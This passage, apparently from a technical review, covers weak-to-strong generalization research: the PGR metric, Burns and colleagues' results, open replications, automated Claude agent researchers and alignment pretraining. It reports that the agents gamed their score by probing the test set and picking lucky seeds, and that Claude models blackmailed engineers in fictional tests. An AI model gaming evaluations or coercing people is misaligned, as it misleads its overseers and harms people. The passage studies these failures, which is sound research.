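Random errors in the test labels, at rate $\varepsilon$, shrink every measured difference between models by the factor $1-2\varepsilon$. PGR is a ratio of such differences, so the factor cancels and the expected value stays the same. But at ε = 0.25, a real gap of 20 points is measured as 10, which makes PGR about twice as sensitive to noise. Systematic errors do not cancel. For example, if the people who supplied the test answers also favored tidy comments, a student model that favors them will score higher for doing so.

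A developer would also want to compare the student with the strong model before any fine-tuning, which PGR doesn't do. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found that students of much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model did without labels, even when they beat the supervisor. PGR also omits a comparison with a strong model trained directly on the available correct labels, such as those used to make the supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes a second measure for this, the outperforming ratio. When it is below 1, a developer would do better to fine-tune the strong model on the few correct labels, which also takes less computation than using a weak supervisor.

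The ceiling may overstate the strong model's existing ability at the task, which Burns and colleagues intend it to represent. Training on correct labels can also add new ability, so a student with a PGR of 0.8 may already be using all the ability it had before fine-tuning.

### Results from language tasks, chess and ChatGPT's preference data

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination, but the share of the gap they recovered depended heavily on the task.

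| Task | What the model has to do | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Put an example in one of two classes, such as right and wrong answers | Above 20% even across very wide gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Find the best next move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Bootstrapping |
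| ChatGPT reward modelling | Predict which of two answers a person preferred | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Unsupervised fine-tuning |

On the language tasks, which ranged from ethics to sentiment, larger students recovered a larger share of the gap, but on chess they recovered a smaller share for a given supervisor. The paper does not settle why the language tasks and the preference data gave such different results.

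The preference data matters most here because preference training depends on reward models of this kind. Plain fine-tuning recovered very little on that data. The "correct" labels in this experiment were also people's recorded choices, so the ceiling was a model trained on human annotations, including any errors. Burns and colleagues measured only how well the reward models predicted these choices, and did not train a language model against the rewards.

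### Three additions to plain fine-tuning

Plain fine-tuning rewards the student for agreeing with its supervisor even where the supervisor is wrong. The confidence loss weakens that pressure by making the student's own opinion part of the target. Let $f(x)$ be the probability the student gives to the answer "correct" on example $x$, and $f_w(x)$ the probability the weak supervisor gave. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),\, f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),\, \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

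CE is cross-entropy, the same logarithmic loss as in fine-tuning, and here it compares the student's probability with a target. $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's current prediction, rounded to 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much this rounded prediction counts. The two terms combine into one, so using this loss is the same as training on the blended label $(1-\alpha)f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f_t(x)$.

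Suppose the supervisor gives a payment program a 0.3 probability of being sound, while the student gives it 0.8, which is above the threshold for rounding up to 1. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student's estimate down towards 0.3. With α = 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so training raises the student's estimate slightly. Over the first fifth of training, Burns and colleagues raised α from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the rest. The gradual increase gives the student time to learn from the labels what the task is.

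With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues report that GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Students trained with the confidence loss also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. For small students, the loss was slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, and it did not solve the problem on ChatGPT's preference data.

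The method also relies on knowing roughly how common each class is. Burns and colleagues set $t$ so that half the examples in each batch fell above it, which suited datasets they had balanced themselves. If one payment program in a hundred leaks, the same threshold would push the student to label half of them leaky. For uneven classes, they recommend setting the threshold from the supervisor's predictions. But this reintroduces the supervisor's errors, since a supervisor that misses most leaks will underestimate how common they are. The loss also reinforces the student's existing predictions, including the wrong ones.

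Bootstrapping replaces one large jump in ability with several smaller ones. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels new data for an even larger one. Burns and colleagues tried it on chess, where plain fine-tuning had worked only across small gaps. They placed two intermediate models between supervisor and student and gave each step 50,000 new puzzles. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the student, where before it had levelled off. Preliminary trials brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on the preference data. Smaller steps had little to improve in those settings because a wider gap had not lowered PGR there.

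*Trust Functions* (2026) combines such a chain with filtering. It trains a small network to predict, from the weak model's internal states, which of its labels are correct, and gives the student only the labels the network rates most likely to be correct. Repeating this over several generations of students gave better results than a single transfer from the weakest model to the strongest.

Unsupervised fine-tuning is the addition that helped on ChatGPT's preference data. Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate answers, good and bad, without showing it which answers people had preferred. They aimed to make the relevant concepts more salient to the model. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The extra training also improves a model that learns from correct labels, so they used that improved model as the ceiling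 when computing PGR. However, some of the candidate answers came from people or stronger models, and a student can learn from them what a good answer looks like. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest collecting answers only from weaker models.

Burns and colleagues found no benefit from many standard remedies for noisy labels, including a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels, stronger regularization and averaging model weights, although they did not tune each method thoroughly. Keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident in helped when about 60% of labels were right, but not when 70 to 80% were. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that filtering also lowers the quality of the remaining questions, and that the student then does badly on hard ones. That paper improves the labels and the questions together, and reports a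 PGR of up to 100% for some models on mathematics.

### A replication with open models

The OpenAI experiments used models and preference data that outsiders could not obtain. EleutherAI, an open-model research group, repeated the basic test on 25 language datasets, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba to supervise an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. On four datasets, the supervisor, the student and a Llama model trained on correct labels were all almost perfect, so there was no gap to recover. The student beat its supervisor on each of the other 21.

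Attempts to improve on this mostly failed. EleutherAI used the trained student to relabel its own training data and then trained a fresh copy on the result, but two rounds of this brought no consistent gain. EleutherAI also fitted simple classifiers, called probes, to the strong model's internal activations. Training on the probes' predictions did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training, and so did training after removing the examples on which the probes and the supervisor disagreed most.

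The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. A fair coin would give 16 or more heads in 21 tosses only about 1% of the time, but two tests that account for the size of the differences gave weaker evidence, with p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. This does not contradict the original result, because Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at comparable model sizes and found the large gains with much larger students.

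EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already draw out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. Its more practical conclusion is that, because results vary so much between datasets, a developer needs a source of truth more reliable than ordinary human labels to check whether a student has generalized as intended.

### Claude agents searching for better methods

A test that produces a single number can be automated. Wen, Qiu and colleagues did this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed training methods, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The supervisor was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and the student a 4-billion-parameter one, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier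 methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the people tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. Each agent also started from a different suggested direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without those suggestions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human score.

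One of the methods, with a PGR of 0.78, directly estimates the error probability η(z) for each pair. It first asks the untrained strong model which answer is better, using several wordings and both orders. From these replies and the supervisor's confidence, it fits a model of how often the supervisor errs on each kind of example. Bayes' rule then combines the two opinions. Suppose the strong model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better and the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such pairs, the probability of A becomes

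$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73$$

and the label changes to A. If the supervisor is right 95% of the time, the probability of A falls to 0.17 and the label stays at B. The student trains on these revised probabilities, its own predictions replace the untrained model's opinion, and the cycle runs twice.

The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to tasks that the agents had not worked on, and could adjust settings but not change the methods themselves.

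| | Chat preferences | Checking mathematics | Checking code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | – | 0.75 | Worse than the weak supervisor |

The second method relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much worse on code than on mathematics. Wen and colleagues also tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method gained half a point, which is within the noise. The untrained model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they could have drawn those preferences out better, since they only asked for a one-token choice between A and B. Anthropic's summary calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as the one that scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 has not been tested at that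 scale.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, so an agent could find the correct answer to a test question by changing its prediction and checking whether the score rose. Others trained with many random seeds and kept whichever scored best by chance, ran the programs they were supposed to judge, or noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right. The researchers had predicted none of these hacks, and disqualified the ones they detected. Because the agents could query the chat test set freely, it had in effect become part of development, so the results on mathematics and code are better evidence than the chat score of 0.97.

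Chen, Wen and Kirchner made this part of the design stricter in a later project on other alignment failures, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They hid the test examples from their agents and used the operating system to block all access to one benchmark.

### Two differences from the real problem

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their experiment may be easier than supervising a model that surpasses people. The first is that a future model may be better at imitating its supervisors' mistakes. It will have read an enormous amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a human annotator would approve. The students in the experiment had no such practice with the mistakes of small language models, and larger students reproduced those mistakes less often.

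Further tests in the same paper suggest that this difference is serious. In one, the researchers added a line to every question that stated the supervisor's answer and asked for the student's own, which made copying trivial. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to about 0.05 with the confidence loss. In another test, they kept the number of wrong labels fixed and changed only which questions had them. Students mostly did not reproduce random errors and kept improving, but they quickly learned the pattern when the errors were on the longest questions. A preference for tidy comments is a similarly simple pattern, which a student could learn just as easily.

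The second difference is that the pretraining text already contains human-level answers to many of the test questions. A simple science question from one of the datasets has very likely appeared, in some form, in GPT-4's training text. Drawing out an answer that people have written down many times may be easier than drawing out knowledge that no one has expressed.

Burns and colleagues checked this with images. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise newer vision models that had learned from images without labels and so had never seen the task's answers.

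| Student | Supervisor | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students beat AlexNet by a clear margin, so leaked answers can't explain all of the effect. But people are good at sorting photographs, and the result may not carry over to knowledge that people lack. The more accurate student has the lower PGR because its ceiling is much higher, which is another reason to report accuracies alongside the ratio.

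In the original design, the weak supervisor labels the same kind of data it was trained on, whereas human experts supervising a superhuman model would have to judge work unlike any they had seen before. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) studies this case using several weak supervisors, with the student learning how much weight to give each. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, without being told which one was best.

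Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test datasets are too convenient. They tested related methods, which train on easy examples or without labels, on datasets with three kinds of complication. Some datasets contained a feature more conspicuous to the model than the truth, such as a character in the prompt agreeing with one of two solutions. Some had very uneven classes, and some mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. No method did reliably well on any of the three. They did not test weak supervisors, but the language datasets of Burns and colleagues are also convenient in at least one way, because their classes are balanced.

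On preference data, PGR counts every move away from the supervisor and towards the reference labels as an improvement. But when people supervise a stronger model, there are no reference labels, and a student that departs from their choices may be correcting a mistake or overriding something they actually want. Burns and colleagues also assume that the pretrained model has no long-term goals of its own and does not deceive, so their experiments do not test what happens when a student deliberately hides what it knows.

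### People as the weak supervisor

Some of these differences disappear if the weak supervisor is a person. The student then trains on labels with real human errors, which it may be good at imitating. Burns and colleagues suggest, for example, having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise today's strongest models. The developer still needs a task whose answers somebody knows, and there are three main ways to set one up.

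One way to make human annotators weaker is to hurry them on a task they could otherwise do. Ye and colleagues had workers write answers to 1,000 everyday instructions, in one or two minutes each, and trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the answers. Asked to explain a random forest, a machine-learning method, one worker described an unmapped woodland. A model trained on the workers' answers explained the term correctly, and another worker preferred its answer to the first worker's. Hurried workers make realistic errors through carelessness and ignorance, but they could still compare answers fairly well, so the test was a mild one.

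Another way is to have non-experts supervise the model on a task that experts can check. Researchers call this sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) made it the basis of a research programme. Non-experts try to get good work out of the model without expert help, and experts only judge the result, comparing it with what the model does under their own careful supervision. In the paper's experiment, people answered hard questions by questioning a language model in conversation, a simple strategy that worked imperfectly but surprisingly well. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software planning, where a user who cannot fully specify or check a program works with a model on the program's requirements document. Sandwiching usually tests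 ways to improve the supervisor's judgement, whereas the weak-to-strong experiments leave the labels bad and change the training. Sandwiching can test either approach, but only until the model surpasses the experts.

The third way is to find a question that people answer badly but whose answer is already on record. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was the man's. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so no expert had to judge. Five annotators were right on 60% of 100 test pairs, while a model given correct labels reached 80%. The model did much worse when the researchers put the annotators' labels in its prompt as examples. Those labels were only 53.8% accurate, barely better than guessing, so they gave the model almost nothing to learn from. But unlike in hurried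 and sandwiched tasks, the model is better at this task than the people supplying the labels, and the correct answers do not depend on anyone's ability to judge.

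## What pretraining must supply before weak labels can work

Every strong student in the experiments above had been pretrained before it saw a weak label. The usual explanation for weak-to-strong generalization is that the student learned most of the task from its pretraining text, and the supervisor's labels only indicate which of its abilities to use. Researchers call this elicitation, as opposed to teaching the model something new.

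### The elicitation argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The strong model already represents the intended concept, such as whether a program leaks data.
2. The weak labels correlate with that concept.
3. Fine-tuning on the labels therefore selects the concept and does not have to build it.

If this is right, a supervisor only has to point at a task, which takes far less ability than doing it.

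The best evidence that the pretrained network already contains the concept comes from students whose network stays frozen. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) recounts that Burns and colleagues found students could draw on their existing abilities even when training only fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal activations. Training of this kind cannot build new features. Training the whole network worked better still. Burns and colleagues suggested that this was because fine-tuning makes a concept more salient, or easier for the model to use, so even on their account training does somewhat more than select an existing concept.

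Even a model that is strong in general may lack the concept a particular task requires, or not have it in a usable form. In the Claude agents' experiments, for instance, the student's untrained judgement of code was poor.

The premise about correlation is too weak, because the labels have to match the intended concept better than they match any other concept the student finds equally easy to use. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 pairs of payment programs, each with one sound program and one leaky one. The sound program has the tidier comments in 800 pairs, and the leaky one does in the other 200. Annotators who always choose the tidier program will be right 80% of the time, so their labels correlate well with soundness. But the labels match tidiness perfectly, so a student that represents both concepts will fit them best by choosing tidiness. If the annotators instead notice the leak in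 120 of the 200 pairs and choose the sound program there, soundness matches 920 labels and tidiness matches 880, so soundness fits better. The other 800 pairs don't affect which concept fits better, because both concepts favor the same program in each of them.

### A student that starts near the truth

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) states the argument geometrically. An example is a point $x$ in a space of $d$ dimensions, and its correct answer depends only on its position along one direction, $y = f(v_* \cdot x)$, where $f$ is a fixed curve. The supervisor uses the same formula with a wrong direction, $v_{\text{weak}}$, and the student has to find a direction $w$. All three directions have length 1, so $w \cdot v_*$ is 1 when the student is exactly right and 0 when its direction is unrelated to $v_*$.

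In this model, pretraining finds the direction along which unlabelled data varies most, and the student starts from that direction. This helps if the direction is close to $v_*$. A student without pretraining starts in a random direction, which in 10,000 dimensions typically has a correlation of about 0.01 with $v_*$. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier proof to show that for hard concepts, meaning those with no simple linear or quadratic trend, such a student makes almost no progress even when every label is correct. The proof assumes that the number of examples grows in proportion to $d$.

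Things are different inside a region around the truth, where $w \cdot v_* \ge \tau$. There, the correct labels would pull the student steadily towards $v_*$, and the supervisor's mistakes can deflect that pull only by a limited amount φ. For a student that starts inside the region, the expected squared distance from the truth after $T$ training steps satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\|w_T - v_*\|^2 \le \Big(1-\tfrac{\delta\mu}{d}\Big)^T (2-2\tau) + \Big[1-\Big(1-\tfrac{\delta\mu}{d}\Big)^T\Big]\Big(\tfrac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \tfrac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}\Big) + \tilde{O}(d^{-1/2})$$

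| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $2-2\tau$ | Squared distance from the truth at the edge of the region, the worst permitted start |
| $(1-\delta\mu/d)^T$ | Weight still on that starting distance after $T$ steps, which shrinks as training goes on |
| $7\delta G/\mu$ | Jitter from learning on one example at a time; it grows with the step size δ and with $G$, which limits the size of the updates |
| $2\phi^2/\mu^2$ | Lasting error from the supervisor's bias φ, set against μ, the strength of the pull towards the truth |
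| $\tilde{O}(d^{-1/2})$ | A remainder that vanishes as the number of dimensions grows |

If τ = 0.7, the starting distance is 0.6. If the jitter and bias terms add up to 0.2 and we ignore the remainder, the bound is 0.4 once the weight on the starting distance has fallen to a half, and it then approaches 0.2 without going below it. Halving the supervisor's bias would cut the bias term to a quarter of its size, but more labels from the same supervisor would not reduce it.

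The bound has no term for the supervisor's own distance from the truth, so it does not by itself prove that the student outperforms the supervisor. In this model, a student that adopted $v_{\text{weak}}$ would reproduce all the labels exactly. In simulations, well-placed students first improved past the supervisor, then levelled off, and with much more training drifted back towards the supervisor's error. The labels still helped, because with a suitable learning rate even a student that started with a larger error than the supervisor's ended with a smaller one.

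The theory also gives little idea of how good pretraining has to be. For three example curves, the proof works only within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the truth, while in simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees.

Yao and colleagues then tested real models at many points in their pretraining, using 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open language models. The supervisors were models of about 1 billion parameters from the same families. The tasks were to predict which answer in a pair was more helpful or more harmless. Each dataset supplied 4,000 correctly labelled examples, 4,000 for the supervisor to label and 4,000 for testing. Students built on the earliest checkpoints, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, failed to beat their supervisors. With later checkpoints, the students' accuracy rose past the supervisor's level and eventually fluctuated without improving further.

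For each checkpoint, the researchers also fitted a linear probe to the model's activations, using correct labels. Over the first 50 checkpoints, probe accuracy accounted for 44% to 90% of the variation in student accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. For Pythia, it predicted student accuracy much better than the model's ordinary evaluation loss did (90% and 66% of the variation, against 26% and 37%). For OLMo on helpfulness, loss did as well as the probe (45% against 44%).

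These correlations are less informative than they look. The paper describes the student as a linear layer on a frozen checkpoint, which makes it nearly the same as the probe. The two differ mainly in whose labels they learned from, so their accuracies should rise together. The experiment also covers only two preference tasks and models of about 7 billion parameters. Because the failures came early in pretraining, the experiment offers little help to a developer choosing between finished base models.

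### A student that knows only roughly where to look

Awano and Suzuki assume less about what the student knows. In their model, the true reward is a sum over several tasks, each depending on its own direction $\theta_k$:

$$r^*(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k^*(\theta_k \cdot x)$$

In pretraining, the student has learned a subspace for each task, with far fewer dimensions than the whole space, but not the direction within it. For example, it might have learned which features of a program relate to security but not how they combine to make a program safe. The supervisor is a small network that has already learned the direction for one target task almost perfectly and has learned nothing about the other tasks.

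The student generates examples, nearly all of them inside the target task's subspace. The supervisor scores each one, the training procedure applies a nonlinear transformation to the score, and the student takes a small learning step. Awano and Suzuki prove that the number of steps the student needs to find the target direction grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$, where $s$ is the size of the subspace, and does not depend on the size of the whole space. The student also keeps the directions it had learned for other tasks, provided the target task uses few enough of the student's neurons or has enough weight in the reward.

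The paper compares this with standard fine-tuning, which draws examples from the whole space and uses correct scores for the target task. Standard fine-tuning can erase what the model knew about related tasks. For example, a neuron may already represent a related task whose direction has a correlation of 0.3 with the target direction. In a subspace of 128 dimensions, the neurons meant to learn the target start from random directions, with a typical correlation of about 0.09. In the paper's simulation, the pull towards the target grows with the cube of this correlation, so it is about 39 times as strong for the related neuron, before a correction for how many neurons serve each task. The related neuron reaches the target direction first and no longer represents the related task.

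| | Steps | Target neurons' alignment with the target | What happened to the related task's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training | 10,000 | About 0.95 | Kept an alignment of about 1.0 with their own direction |
| Standard fine-tuning | 20 million | Not yet converged | Moved to an alignment of about 0.8 with the target |

The advantage comes from the choice of examples and the transformation of the scores, not from the labels being weak, since standard fine-tuning had correct ones. The student does not become better than its supervisor at the target task, because the supervisor's error limits how closely the student can approach the true direction. Awano and Suzuki count the student as stronger because it also keeps abilities that the supervisor never had. So the paper explains how a supervisor can draw out a student's partial knowledge without damaging its other abilities,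 but not how a student corrects its supervisor's mistakes.

The proofs cover only the first layer of a two-layer network. Training the second layer on the supervisor's scores would tend to disable the other tasks, because the scores contain no information about them. Awano and Suzuki suggest a penalty for moving away from the starting parameters, similar to the KL penalty in preference training.

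Awano and Suzuki's model also suggests why unsupervised fine-tuning on the conversations raised PGR on ChatGPT's preference data. In their model, the fine-tuning concentrates the student on the relevant subspace, but it may also pull neurons for other tasks into that subspace and make forgetting worse.

### Students that win without pretraining

Yao and colleagues call pretraining necessary for weak-to-strong generalization in language models, but they also list several proofs that a student can beat its supervisor from a random start. In one, both models are networks with random, fixed features, but the student has more of them, and training stops early. Others use convolutional networks or rely on regularization, which discourages a model from fitting every detail of its labels. In each case, the larger student learns consistent patterns in the data before it fits the supervisor's scattered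 mistakes.

Such a student does build the concept from the labels, so elicitation cannot fully explain weak-to-strong generalization. The disagreement with Yao and colleagues comes mostly from the choice of tasks. They chose concepts so hard that a student starting from scratch fails even when trained on correct labels, so pretraining is bound to look indispensable. The proofs that assume no pretraining concern tasks where the student's structure already favours the true pattern.

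The truth must be easier for the student to learn than the supervisor's errors, and this condition is hard to meet in superalignment. For example, a supervisor's preference for tidy comments is much easier to learn than what makes a payment system secure. For tasks like this one, pretraining remains the most plausible source of the concept the student needs.

### Choosing pretraining text for alignment

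If pretraining supplies the concepts that labels select from, a developer might choose pretraining text that teaches the concepts the labels will need. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues brought human preferences into pretraining by marking passages with control sequences, which let a model learn from undesirable text while keeping it distinct from the rest. A person or a program has to judge the passages first, so this moves part of the labelling problem to an earlier stage.

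More recent work adds or removes text about AI itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on a filtered version without documents that discussed AI or hostile non-human minds, which were about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories. In one model's documents AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. They tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the questions based on articles, but not those in the questions based on textbooks.

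| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article-based | Misaligned choices, textbook-based |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained on good examples chose the misaligned option on 9% of article-based questions, against 34% for the one pretrained on ordinary text. The documents also worked when added only in the last 1% of base-model training, giving 15.2% misaligned choices after the later stages, against 13.2% when they were included throughout. Training on the documents lowered average scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points.

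These are small models, trained once each and tested on two-option questions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used about 340 million tokens of the same documents to midtrain a model the size of its o4-mini. Midtraining is a late phase of pretraining on selected text, before fine-tuning. OpenAI trained one copy on the good examples, another on the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training. On the multiple-choice questions, the three models came out in the expected order, with smaller gaps. In realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On agentic tasks, the averages did not differ significantly.

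OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more salient, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly. Consistent with this, Tice and colleagues found that after fine-tuning and DPO, their model pretrained on examples of AI behaving badly made fewer misaligned choices than the one pretrained on ordinary text. This fits the elicitation argument quite well, since the documents may mainly have given the models a clearer concept of misbehaviour, which later training could then teach them to avoid. That would also explain why removing text about AI helped less than adding good examples, since filtering leaves a model with hardly any examples of AI facing such choices.

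But a clearer concept does not guarantee better behaviour. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) began removing or rephrasing harmful text after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. Linear probes separated safe from harmful examples more cleanly in models where this began earlier. Under ordinary text generation, though, the models that best resisted harmful use were often those where it began at 20% or 60%, especially after further fine-tuning on harmless data. Starting at 0% worked better when the developers also steered the model towards safe answers as it generated text.

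Results from Anthropic are more favourable than OpenAI's. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. They concluded that safety training had covered conversations but hardly any tasks with tools, and that in situations the training barely covered, the model acted as its pretraining text had led it to expect an AI to act. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories of AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They report that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. Both the documents and the later training differed from OpenAI's, so comparing the two results does not show which difference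 mattered.

Text of this kind can also affect what a model learns from ambiguous demonstrations. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues found that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the documents they had trained on earlier explained the demonstrated behaviour differently. In tests published by Anthropic, training on 41 million tokens of such documents before fine-tuning worked better than fine-tuning alone at every fine-tuning dataset size tried, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

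The effect is fragile when some labels are wrong rather than ambiguous. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers that follow a charter of fair rules. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 demonstrations in which the fair choice was also the most profitable one. In later tests where the fair and profitable choices differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, favoured profit over the charter, it followed the charter only 13% of the time. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers changed in the opposite direction, choosing profit 46% of the time instead of 92%.

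These 164 demonstrations have the same role as the 200 awkward pairs of payment programs. The other 98% fitted both motives, so only these 164 could separate the two, and they all favoured profit. A 2% error rate is also very low for labels on hard tasks. When the researchers instead made 10% of the demonstrations favour the charter and 10% favour profit, both motives still weakened. Documents about good behaviour can therefore determine which motive a model learns when the labels fit both, but they protect poorly against systematic errors in the labels.

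They also carried over only weakly to rules that nobody had demonstrated. In another experiment, all the fine-tuning demonstrations favoured the charter but illustrated only five of its seven clauses. Compliance with the other two rose from 19% without the charter documents to 53% with them, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller model. The gain shrank further when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone apply them. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once and note that companies may have better methods than the public ones the study copied.

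### Checks on a base model

Before paying for training labels, a developer can test the base model on the known-answer items used to measure label error. The simplest test is to ask the model for the answers, including a few solved examples in the prompt and trying several wordings and both orders of each pair. If the model is right more often than the annotators, it already has the concept in usable form. A poor score is less conclusive, since the model may represent the concept even if the prompt does not bring it out.

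A linear probe can find knowledge of that kind. Yao and colleagues fed each example to the model, recorded the activations at the last token, fitted a linear classifier on four fifths of the examples and tested it on the rest. With 200 items, that leaves 40 for testing, and an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about seven points. A developer with so few items should rotate which ones are held out for testing. If a probe trained on correct answers is less accurate than the annotators, a student trained on the annotators' labels is unlikely to surpass them, although it might if the whole network is trained.

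The developer should also test whether a tempting wrong concept is more prominent than the right one. For the payment programs, this means fitting the probe only on pairs where the sound program is also tidier, then testing it on pairs where the leaky program is tidier. If the probe picks the leaky program, it has learned tidiness, and a student trained on annotators' choices will probably do the same. The test takes a few dozen pairs chosen so that tidiness and soundness conflict, which are more useful here than hundreds of easy pairs.

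After a developer adds documents about good behaviour, asking the model about its values is a poor test. The model that Baines and colleagues turned towards profit still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. A better test is to do a short trial run of fine-tuning, in which about 2% of the examples contain the error that annotators are likely to make, and then give the model tasks in which it has to act.

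If the probe finds nothing, the developer can try another base model, or continue pretraining on unlabelled text from the task and fit the probe again.

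## Learning from flawed demonstrations and ratings of single answers

With a suitable base model in hand, a developer usually fine-tunes it on demonstrations. Suppose that annotators answer prompt $x$ with text $y$ at a frequency $q(y\mid x)$. With unlimited demonstrations, the average SFT loss on this prompt is

$$-\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log P_\theta(y\mid x) = H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,P_\theta\big)$$

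The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied the annotators' answers are and does not depend on the model. The other term is zero only when $P_\theta = q$, so a model with enough capacity will give each answer exactly as often as the annotators do. A model that always gave its most common kind of answer would avoid a security leak that appears in 30% of a prompt's demonstrations, but would always reproduce one that appears in 60%. If a weak supervisor always gives the same answer to a prompt, the student copies it. Burns and colleagues therefore expect a PGR of zero with unlimited data.

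Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, prove a similar limit for fine-tuning with a KL penalty. The student picks up the supervisor's noise if the penalty is small, and keeps its old behaviour if the penalty is large. For example, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on pirate-style answers from a weaker model, Falcon-7B. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the original GPT-3.5 listed several, but the fine-tuned version replied in a pirate's voice that it would give some and then gave none.

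However, the proof treats each prompt separately. The student fits one distribution of answers to one noisy label and is then tested on the same prompt, so nothing it learns from one prompt can correct its answer to another. A real student can end up better than its labels because it uses the same parameters for every prompt, sees a limited number of labels, and often can't fit the supervisor's mistakes without getting other examples wrong.

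### The misfit inequality

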